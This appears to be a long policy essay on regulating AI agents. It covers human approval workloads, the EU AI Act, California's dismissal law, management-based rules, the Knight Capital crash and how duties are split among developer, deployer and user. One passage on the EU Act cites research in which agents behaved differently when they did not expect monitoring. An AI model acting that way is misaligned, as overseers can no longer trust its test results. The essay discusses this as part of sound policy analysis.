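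The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle. Uber's design also prevented the system from braking in an emergency to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator to do so. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

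At 45 mph, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 20 metres in one second. A driver who was watching the road and saw the pedestrian when the car first detected her would have had room to stop, but the operator looked up too late to do so.

The operator had the authority to brake and a clear view of a lit road, but she was not paying attention, and Uber had done little to make sure she was. The NTSB criticised the company for overseeing its operators ineffectively and for having no adequate way to deal with "automation complacency". A car that drives well for 19 minutes gives its supervisor very little to do, as does an agent that has cleaned 5,000 records without a mistake. A firm that relies on supervision should therefore have to show how it will notice when the supervisor stops watching, and what the tool will do then.

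### Working out an attention budget

A reviewer's attention is limited, so a firm has to choose which actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, 15 of them irreversible. If an employee reviews all 300 at ten seconds each, the work takes 50 minutes and the employee may start approving them automatically. Reviewing only the 15 irreversible actions takes 30 minutes, even at two minutes each.

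Suppose also that each year 20 of the irreversible actions are harmful and cost $10,000 each, and 20 of the reversible ones are harmful and cost $500 each to fix. Without review, the harmful actions would cost $210,000 a year. All these figures are invented, including the share of harmful actions that the employee catches.

| | Approve everything | Approve irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
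| Requests a day | 300 | 15 |
| Time for each request | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total time a day | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Harmful irreversible actions caught | 10% | 70% |
| Harmful reversible actions caught | 10% | None |
| Yearly loss that remains | $189,000 | $70,000 |

The second design takes less time and prevents much more harm. A person who quickly reviews every action would have to catch two thirds of the harmful ones to prevent as much harm.

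The drawback of the second design is that nobody reviews the other 285 actions. If the software wrongly labels a deletion as reversible, perhaps because it relies on a backup that no longer works, the employee will never see that deletion. Small mistakes can also build up unnoticed, for example if an agent corrupts a few addresses every day.

The employee could use the 20 minutes saved to check a sample of ten of the 285 reversible actions each day, at two minutes each. If the agent were getting a tenth of them wrong, and the employee recognised every mistake, the sample would have a 65% chance of revealing the problem on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. The sample is good at finding repeated mistakes, but it would have only a 3.5% chance of including any particular action. That makes it nearly useless for finding a single mistake, which is acceptable only because somebody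 can undo these actions.

Firms can also divide actions by who they might harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but personally reviews anything that affects other teams. A regulator concerned about third parties might prefer his method. The best rule for the wholesaler may combine the two and require approval for anything that is irreversible or goes to a customer.

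A busy firm will be tempted to keep the shorter list of requests but also cut the two minutes spent on each. If the employee spends ten seconds on each of the 15 irreversible actions, reviewing them takes two and a half minutes a day, and most of the benefit may disappear. An activity log that records how long each approval took would show this.

### What the laws require

#### The EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and will apply to the first of them in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* makes the amount of oversight depend on a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

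The supplier has to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 covers most of what a reviewer needs to see, understand and refuse requests, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many a reviewer may receive. A supplier could argue that 300 approvals a day are proportionate to a risky system, although Anthropic's results suggest that the last 250 would be almost worthless. A regulator could answer that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

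The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the warning will not help much if the customer gives one employee the work of three. An inspector would also struggle to show that a reviewer was unaware of the bias, and awareness alone may not change what the reviewer does.

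Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration and border work if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A second person adds little if both review badly, since two people who performed like Anthropic's testers would still miss about three quarters of the errors, even if they failed independently.

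Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, because people use agents to do work largely without supervision. The attention budget partly addresses this problem, since an agent can work alone on most tasks and still wait for approval of a few. But Article 14 would not require even those few approvals for the wholesaler's agent, because it is not a high-risk system.

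#### California

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) covers one kind of decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Employment Law Report, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In 2025 he vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools.

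CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the new law bars employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based solely on an automated system. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other relevant information. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must receive a notice that explains this and names a human contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. A violation may cost the employer $500, and the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

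Human review is much better suited to dismissals than to an agent's daily actions. Even a large employer dismisses relatively few people, so a manager can spend an hour on each case. The law also involves the worker, who may have information that neither the software nor the manager has.

The law is weak on what the reviewer has to check. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that a person can end up checking the machine's work with the machine's own numbers. Suppose a warehouse system recommends a warning because a worker was idle for 40 minutes. A manager who opens the scanner data will find 40 idle minutes and may take that as confirmation, even though the worker was looking after an injured colleague. CDF Labor Law expects reviewers to also look at personnel files, work product and interviews with witnesses. But the law accepts the system's data *or* other information,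 so an employer that wants to do the minimum could argue that the system's data is enough. Requiring at least one source that the system did not use would prevent this.

The notice may help more than the review in such a case, because the worker can explain the 40 minutes. But the employer sends the notice when it announces the decision, so the explanation will come late. A $500 penalty is unlikely to make a large company slow down, though the prospect of having to take a worker back might.

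### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that duties like these protect companies more than the public. If an agent deletes the wrong records after a junior employee has clicked "approve", the supplier and the employer can both blame the employee. Yet the employee may have had ten seconds to decide, a vague description and a manager who disliked delays. An approval button does not give the employee knowledge of the risks or control over them. Reed and colleagues explain that regulation assumes the people responsible for an activity have both, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions.

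The Arizona crash partly supports the critics. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but she did not choose the design, which left emergency braking to one person with almost nothing to do.

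Supporters of human approval reply that unless a named person approves a decision, everyone can blame the software. Irlenbusch's survey notes that people may delegate to AI to avoid responsibility. A manager who wants to dismiss an unpopular worker could blame a scoring system, leaving the worker with nobody to argue with. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law, argued more broadly in a California Senate press release that AI must remain a tool under human control.

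Both sides have a point, and a law can satisfy both by holding the right person responsible. Reed and colleagues note that Britain's financial rules explicitly make individuals at regulated firms responsible for foreseeing risks and devising controls. They also argue that a firm has to train its staff and organise their work so that they don't approve an AI's suggestions without checking them. Under this approach, a director at the wholesaler would be responsible for how many requests the employee receives, how much time there is for each, and what happens to someone who refuses one. The employee would be responsible only for ignoring a reasonably visible danger.

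The director would need to know whether the approvals work, and Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to find out. The firm could occasionally mix a fake dangerous request in with the real ones and record whether the employee refuses it. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. One fake request a week would give the firm about 50 results a year. If the employee approved 40 of them, the firm would have good reason to redesign the job before considering whether to replace the employee.

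## Choosing the kind of rule and who must follow it

A legislator who decides that firms must be able to reverse an agent's mistaken deletions still has to choose how to word the duty and whether to give it to the developer, the deployer or the user. The wording determines how much the regulator needs to know about AI tools. The choice of party matters because some parties may be unable to carry out the duty.

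### One duty in five forms

A *prescriptive rule* specifies the safeguard a firm must install, while a *performance rule* sets a result the firm must achieve and lets it choose how. A *management-based rule* requires the firm to identify its own risks, plan for them, carry out the plan and keep reviewing it. The law can also require a firm to publish information about its tool or to pay for the harm the tool causes. The table uses invented numbers to show how each form would apply to the wholesaler's customer-records agent.

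| Form | The supplier's duty | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Keep every deleted record recoverable for 30 days | Which safeguard works in every product, now and after the next redesign |
| Performance | Let no more than one deletion in 10,000 be both wrong and permanent | What rate is tolerable, and how to measure it |
| Management-based | Find out how the agent could delete the wrong records, plan to prevent it, follow the plan, and review it yearly and after each change of model | How to tell a serious plan from an empty one |
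| Disclosure | Publish the agent's error rate on a standard test, and say whether users can undo its deletions | Which test reflects real use, and what buyers will understand |
| Liability | Compensate anyone whom a wrong deletion harms | Little beforehand, though a court must later establish the cause and the loss |

An inspector can check compliance with the prescriptive version in minutes by deleting a test record and asking for it back. But a supplier can comply and still lose data. If the agent merges the daughter's account into her father's by overwriting her address, that isn't a deletion under the rule, so the supplier doesn't have to keep the old address.

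A performance rule could also cover overwriting if the regulator described the result broadly enough, but compliance is much harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one deletion in 10,000 is wrong and permanent, the supplier would need about 30,000 deletions in a row without such a mistake. A supplier with 1,000 customers would soon reach that number, since it equals five jobs the size of the wholesaler's. But somebody would have to confirm that each deletion was right, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

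Where no good measure exists, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets a similar standard for driverless cars, which should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That works for cars because the police and insurers count crashes, but few firms know how many customer records their clerks delete by mistake.

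Performance rules do make it hard for a firm to blame its software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what it does with the output.

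Performance rules are often less strict in practice than their wording suggests. Regulators publish guidance on how to achieve the required result, and are more lenient with firms that followed it but still failed. Reed and colleagues conclude that the firm's duty becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. A performance rule can therefore become a management-based rule without any change in the law.

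Disclosure and liability require the least work from the regulator because buyers assess the disclosures and victims bring the lawsuits. By Shavell's conditions, this approach suits the coding agent's buyer but not the traders with $40 false orders.

### The case for making firms manage their own risks

Coglianese and Crum think management-based rules should be the main way to regulate AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which are useful only if somebody knows where the road goes. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs a person to hold the other end.

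They start from the fact that every rule is a generalisation. A regulator can write one standard for car brakes because brakes do the same job in every car and fail in ways that engineers understand. AI tools have different purposes, models and training data, and a developer may change any of these within weeks. The harms they cause vary just as much. No regulator could specify the right design for all these tools, or even list every output they should never produce.

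Fixed rules can also backfire. If regulators ban the use of race in an AI model to prevent discrimination, the model may learn to discriminate from postcodes instead. Coglianese and Crum warn that such blunt rules can also stop developers from finding and correcting the problem, for example if they need data on race to check whether a model treats racial groups differently.

A management-based rule would instead make the wholesaler's supplier record what its agent is for and how it could fail, test it, fix what the tests reveal, and repeat the process. The regulator could read the records or require an outside auditor to do so. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more night-time testing before the fatal crash in Arizona. They would also set stricter requirements for a firm whose tool had already caused harm, such as monitoring the tool more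 often or getting its plan approved.

They allow for fixed rules where a problem is well understood. The law could require a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks it how to harm themselves, or require AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes.

That exception may cover more of an agent's safeguards than they suggest. The argument from variety is strongest for the model, whose failures are hard to predict, and weaker for the ordinary software around it. A database works much the same way however capable the agent connected to it is. Keeping backups under a separate login was good practice before agents existed and will probably remain so when today's models are obsolete. A legislator could prescribe a few such measures and leave the supplier to find the risks that depend on the model.

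### Evidence from factories and fruit juice

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies in which management-based rules reduced harm. In the first, Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, the rules covered toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted them in the 1990s, requiring plants to review their processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The rules did not specify equipment or limit pollution. Bennear used several years of data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under the rules with the rest. Plants under the rules made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

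Comparing states in this way helps separate the effect of the rules from nationwide changes, but it can't account for every other difference between the states that adopted such rules and those that did not. The figures also come from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than lower releases.

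The second study concerns a food safety method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). A producer using HACCP identifies where contamination could enter its process, then sets and monitors controls at those points. After a large outbreak of illness from apple juice in 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice producers to adopt the method. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, analyzed official data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same years in an unaffected group. They estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

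Minor and Parrett find that the rule's benefits compare favourably with its cost. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of the rule, cites an FDA estimate that the rule's continuing cost is $23 million a year. At that price, each illness avoided costs about $45,000 to $50,000. Whether this is good value depends on how many of the illnesses were serious.

The juice rule also doesn't test planning on its own. Food Safety Magazine explains that the FDA's advisers recommended HACCP together with a "5-log reduction" performance standard, which means cutting the number of germs by a factor of 100,000. The Mercatus Center argues that pasteurisation, not HACCP, solved the problem. The study shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the effect came from planning.

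Coglianese was once more cautious about the method. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, he and Nash reviewed four studies of such strategies and concluded that they can help, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. They also describe research that sorted the managers of paper mills in four countries into types, ranging from "true believers", who looked for ways to do better than the law required, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic duties. A rule that relies on managers' own efforts will achieve the least with laggards, who are often the reason the rule is needed.

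Regulators of factories had good alternatives to this method, such as emissions limits, but Coglianese and Crum think that for many AI risks there is no other practical option, so it is consistent to prefer the method for AI. However, researchers who studied earlier uses of the method had data on pounds of chemicals from factories and on illnesses from health agencies. If a country made suppliers of AI agents manage their own risks tomorrow, nobody could repeat these studies in ten years unless the same law required firms to report incidents.

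### Box-ticking and reasons not to look

Reed and colleagues raise two objections to how such rules work in practice. Microsoft, which sells AI tools that these rules would affect, funded their research.

The first objection, aimed at the EU's AI Act, is that a duty to manage risk can become a list of tasks. The Act describes in detail the processes a firm must have. An official can confirm that a firm tested its system and filed its documents without judging whether the tests were any good. How much the tasks improve safety then depends on how well legislators guessed, years earlier, which ones would be needed. A process that suits credit scoring may be useless for moderating a social network, and the Act may not require any process for a risk that nobody foresaw in 2024.

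Coglianese and Crum similarly accept that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions". Some recent evidence of this comes from Britain, where the Online Safety Act makes online platforms assess their own risks. The communications regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the first year's assessments in December 2025. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom found that many platforms had left out important information about how they governed risks and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

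The second objection is more troubling because it applies even to a firm that takes its duties seriously. By monitoring its tool carefully, the firm creates evidence against itself, when it could have barely looked and said that it didn't know. One discovery can also cause trouble with several regulators. If a bank finds that its lending software is biased, it may have broken financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act.

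Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier's agent makes eight mistaken deletions a year and that the supplier pays a customer $5,000 for each mistake that comes to light. Reviewing the logs would cost $20,000 and reveal all eight, so the supplier would also pay $40,000 in compensation, for a total of $60,000. If it never reviews the logs, customers will notice only two of the mistakes, and it will pay $10,000, saving $50,000 a year.

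A regulator could reverse this by adding a penalty of more than $25,000 to each mistake that proper monitoring would have caught. The two mistakes that come to light would then cost the supplier more than $60,000, so monitoring would be cheaper. A firm that finds a mistake, reports it and repairs the damage should pay no penalty. Britain's data protection regulator already promises to consider self-reporting when deciding how to respond to a breach.

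Despite these objections, Reed and colleagues still do not favor prescriptive rules, because they doubt that regulators can learn enough about agents to tell a whole industry how to manage them. They expect that firms will have to devise their own protections. That conclusion would suit Microsoft, but they also want regulation to cover companies that supply AI to regulated firms, which would include Microsoft. They also want regulators to have access to logs and test results while a system is running.

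Regulators need staff to read all this material. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including economists, lawyers and people who promote AI research. It paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, offered between $200,000 and $340,000 for technical jobs, and the leading AI companies often paid more.

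A regulator with few experts will have to choose whose plans to read. If ten inspectors can each examine 25 plans a year and 5,000 suppliers have to write one, the average supplier's plan will be examined once every 20 years. If only the 500 suppliers with the highest consequence grades have to write a plan, each plan will be examined every two years. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) stresses that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. By that reasoning, requiring plans from fewer suppliers would probably do more good than imposing a larger fine.

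### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets had automated tools that could spend billions of dollars long before AI agents. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires safeguards on the systems that brokers use to send orders to an exchange. WilmerHale, a law firm, explains that a broker must have documented controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The controls must deal with mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed the broker's preset credit and capital limits.

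The rule therefore prescribes some of what the controls must catch, but lets the broker design the controls and set the limits.

The SEC's market access rule had been in effect for about a year when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to the market, but one server was still running old code. UNSW CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that certain orders triggered a known defect, so the software could not recognise when it had filled an order and kept sending more.

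Knight's software had 212 customer orders to fill. It sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, Compliance Week reports. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had two chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order software and identified an error. The SEC found that nobody acted on them that day, although it accepted that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. Knight also had a tool for monitoring its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not connected to the order-entry system, so the orders did not stop when Knight exceeded its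 own capital limits.

The SEC charged Knight with breaking the market access rule, its first case under that rule. Among other failures, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, Investment Executive reports. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

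The rule was in force and did not prevent the disaster, as opponents of mandates can fairly point out. But the kind of control it called for would have limited the damage if Knight had connected its capital limits to its orders. The words "reasonably designed" allowed Knight to use a tool that showed a person the danger but did not stop the orders. A more prescriptive rule requiring orders to stop automatically at the limit would have left less room for this mistake, and an inspector could have tested compliance when markets were calm.

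A prescriptive rule would have helped less with the emails, because no legislator could have known that Knight had a system that sent them, or that they would matter that morning. Finding ignored warnings like these is a job for the firm's own managers, and a management-based rule gives them a reason to do it.

The case also weakens the argument that firms will protect themselves when they bear the loss. Knight had as strong a reason as anyone to prevent a $460 million mistake. Its failure seems to have come from disorganisation, which is harder to deter with lawsuits than greed is. But one disaster does not show how often the rule has worked, because brokers have no reason to publicise the times their limits stop a runaway program.

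Stock orders are unusually easy to limit, because each has a price and a quantity. Payments and deletions can also be measured, so a rule could require agents to stop automatically at an amount or number that the deployer chooses. Like Knight's monitoring tool, a screen showing the wholesaler's 6,000 deletions would help only if someone, in this case the sales manager, happened to be looking at it. A limit on quantity would not help with an agent that writes to customers about disputed bills, because one badly judged email can do the damage.

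### Dividing the duty among developer, deployer and user

Lawyers often assign responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose, using invented figures, that mistaken deletions cost the supplier's 1,000 wholesalers and their customers $2 million a year, and that each party could take one measure against them.

| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
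|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model to ask before mass deletions | $3 million | $1 million | –$2 million |
| Deployer | Adds a way to undo deletions | $150,000 | $1.6 million | $1.45 million |
| Users | Keep their own tested backups, at $400 each | $400,000 | $1.7 million | $1.3 million |

The deployer, which is the wholesaler's software supplier, is the best choice here. Applying the rule to the users would prevent slightly more harm, but each would have to solve the same problem separately, and a regulator would have to check 1,000 firms instead of one.

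The answer changes if many suppliers use the same model. Suppose 200 suppliers use it and have the same problem, and adding a way to undo deletions still leaves them with $80 million of harm a year in total. If the developer's training would prevent half of that, it is now well worth the $3 million. The cheapest place to add the first safeguard may therefore differ from the cheapest place to add the second.

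Curl and Rozenshtein warn that people will often disagree about who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. When an AI system gives bad medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more careful, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked with a doctor. They suggest looking first at the kind of harm. Developers and deployers are usually best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, while deliberate misuse may be a reason to focus on the user. For material that is harmful in any setting, such as child sexual abuse images, they think it may be right to hold every firm in the chain liable for the whole harm.

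Who must follow a rule also affects how narrowly it can apply. A duty on the developer covers every product built on its model, including those that would never delete anything. Regulators can limit a rule to the records agent by placing the duty on its deployer instead, but there are more deployers than developers, and they often have less money and expertise.

Sharing responsibility for the loss is a compromise that can weaken everyone's incentive to prevent it. Suppose a better safeguard would cost the supplier $1 million a year and prevent $1.6 million of harm. A supplier liable for all the harm would buy it, but one liable for half would not, because it would save only $800,000. Making each party liable for the whole loss lets the victim collect from the developer if the supplier is a twelve-person firm that can't pay. But the developer could then have to pay for a mistake caused by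 a login it never saw, and might stop selling to small firms.

Separate duties avoid much of this problem, because each party answers for something that it controls:

- The developer tests its model as part of an agent, tells deployers how it fails, and warns them before changing it.
- The deployer limits what the tool can reach, makes its actions reversible where possible, and reports failures to the developer.
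- The user defines the task, tells the tool about exceptions such as unpaid bills, and gives any human reviewer enough time.

These duties depend on firms sharing information, and Reed and colleagues doubt that firms will do so on their own. Suppliers keep secrets for commercial reasons, and a user may not know what to ask. Britain's financial regulator has had some success with outsourced computer services by regulating the customer. A financial firm must make sure that its supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Many suppliers responded by offering special contracts to financial firms. Suppliers have less reason to do this for a small buyer like the wholesaler, whose business is worth less to them than a bank's, so the law would have to require them directly to disclose information to small buyers.

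The daughter whose account the tool merged into her father's should not have to work out which of the three firms was at fault. She knows the wholesaler, so the law could let her claim from it and leave it to recover the money from its supplier. Reed and colleagues mention a similar rule in a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which makes the user of a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A trader who sent out the goods for a false order that looked ordinary could charge the user for them, while one who received 500 identical orders in a minute might have to bear the loss.

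#### Models that people can download

This division assumes that the developer can still oversee the model after release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor or correct their copies and may not know who has them, so it couldn't carry out a duty to warn every deployer about a new weakness.

The developer's duties then have to apply before it publishes the model, when it can still decide not to. It can test the model with the tools an agent would use, publish the results and describe the known weaknesses. It could also keep a public page of later discoveries, which would take little effort and would not require a list of users.

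The continuing duties have to move to whoever deploys the model. If the wholesaler's supplier builds its agent on a downloaded model, the supplier should have to retest the model and watch for new weaknesses, because nobody else will. This makes a free model more expensive to use, but the supplier has chosen to do without a developer's support. If the sales manager downloads a model at home and connects it to the database, the manager is both deployer and user, and a regulator will probably never find out.

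Safeguards outside the model are the most useful in that case. The company that hosts the database can refuse mass deletions or hold them for a few days, wherever the command came from. Curl and Rozenshtein also see cloud computing companies as a possible point of control when the law can't reach the end user, although a small model can run on an office computer without the cloud. None of these duties will help much against a criminal who downloads a dangerous model, so the decision to publish the model matters more than any later rule.

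### Where current laws fit

Most current laws combine several forms of rule, and few of them would apply to the wholesaler's agent.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main form | Does it cover the customer-records agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Management-based | Not for sales contacts |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | User of a high-risk system | Management-based, with a fixed duty to suspend | Not for sales contacts |
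| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developer | Disclosure, plus management-based duties for the most capable models | Only the model inside it |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large developers | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
| UK financial regulation | Financial firms | Performance | Only if a financial firm uses it |

#### The European Union

Suppose the wholesaler's supplier also sells an agent that sorts job applications, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 9 will require the supplier to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The supplier will have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, look for new risks after the product is on sale, and take account of how much its customers are likely to know.

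Article 26 gives the wholesaler duties too. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, make sure the input data are suitable, monitor the agent and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the agent for human oversight, but that design is of little use unless the wholesaler carries out these duties.

The Act is also meant to pass information down the supply chain. If the supplier built its hiring agent from a developer's general-purpose system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under this year's amendments, the original developer must then give the supplier technical documents, describe known ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. But a developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk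 uses.

Several of the Act's requirements fit agents badly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense for software that recognises images. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. There may be no single correct answer to measure its decisions against. They also cite research in which agents seemed to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently when they did not. A good result in a test before sale is therefore weaker evidence of how such an agent will behave in use.

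The Act also has few rules for companies whose software an agent uses. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, supplied neither the model nor the agent, but its design determined what an agent could destroy with one access token. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act relies mainly on contracts to govern such companies. People cannot sue under the Act for a breach, although they may have claims under other laws. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected would therefore depend largely on an understaffed regulator.

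Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document how they trained and tested a model and to give information to the firms that build on it. For the most capable models, a voluntary code of practice sets out how to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that follow the code are presumed to comply with the Act. The code calls for testing a model with tools and over long sequences of actions, which is how an agent would use it, but a model could pass all these tests and still misunderstand a phrase such as "dead account".

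#### American states

California and New York have laws for developers of frontier models, and Illinois has since passed one. California's law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's is similar but allows only 72 hours for a report. The developer still decides how to manage the risks, so these laws rely mostly on disclosure.

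Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the two laws avoid the EU's difficulty with classifying a system by its purpose because they look at the size of the developer instead. However, they do not cover highly capable agents from smaller companies. They also concern disasters far larger than most failures of an office tool. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The deletion at PocketOS would fall far below that threshold. Illinois also regulates those who use AI, with a law against discriminatory AI in hiring.

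A stricter law could require approval before a developer released a frontier model. This is the most demanding option for a regulator, which would have to judge a model before anyone had used it widely. A refusal would also affect every product that might have used the model, including harmless ones.

A law could instead make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. That would be closer to what the traders with false orders need, although they would still have to find out whose model placed the orders. A developer might also have to pay for a supplier's careless choice of permissions, so the law would have to specify whether the developer could recover the money from the supplier.

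#### Britain

Britain has no general AI law, so the rules for an AI agent depend on the industry that uses it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets results that financial firms must achieve for their customers. Reed and colleagues thought the FCA was unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as a defence, given its earlier statements. The FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, leaves that question to future reform of liability law.

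The Mills Review accepts that AI agents may make it harder to trace a decision to someone the regulator can hold responsible. It also warns that many firms use the same models and cloud services, so a change in one of them could harm customers across the industry before any single firm noticed a pattern. It recommends that the FCA develop its own AI agents to help supervise firms. That might ease the shortage of inspectors, but the FCA would have to make sure that its agents did not miss the same problems as the agents they were supervising.

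Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and take part in exercises. The largest AI developers are likely to be designated once banks depend on their models. A small supplier whose agent moved customers' money into the wrong accounts would be unlikely to be designated, and the bank that chose it would be held responsible for the result.
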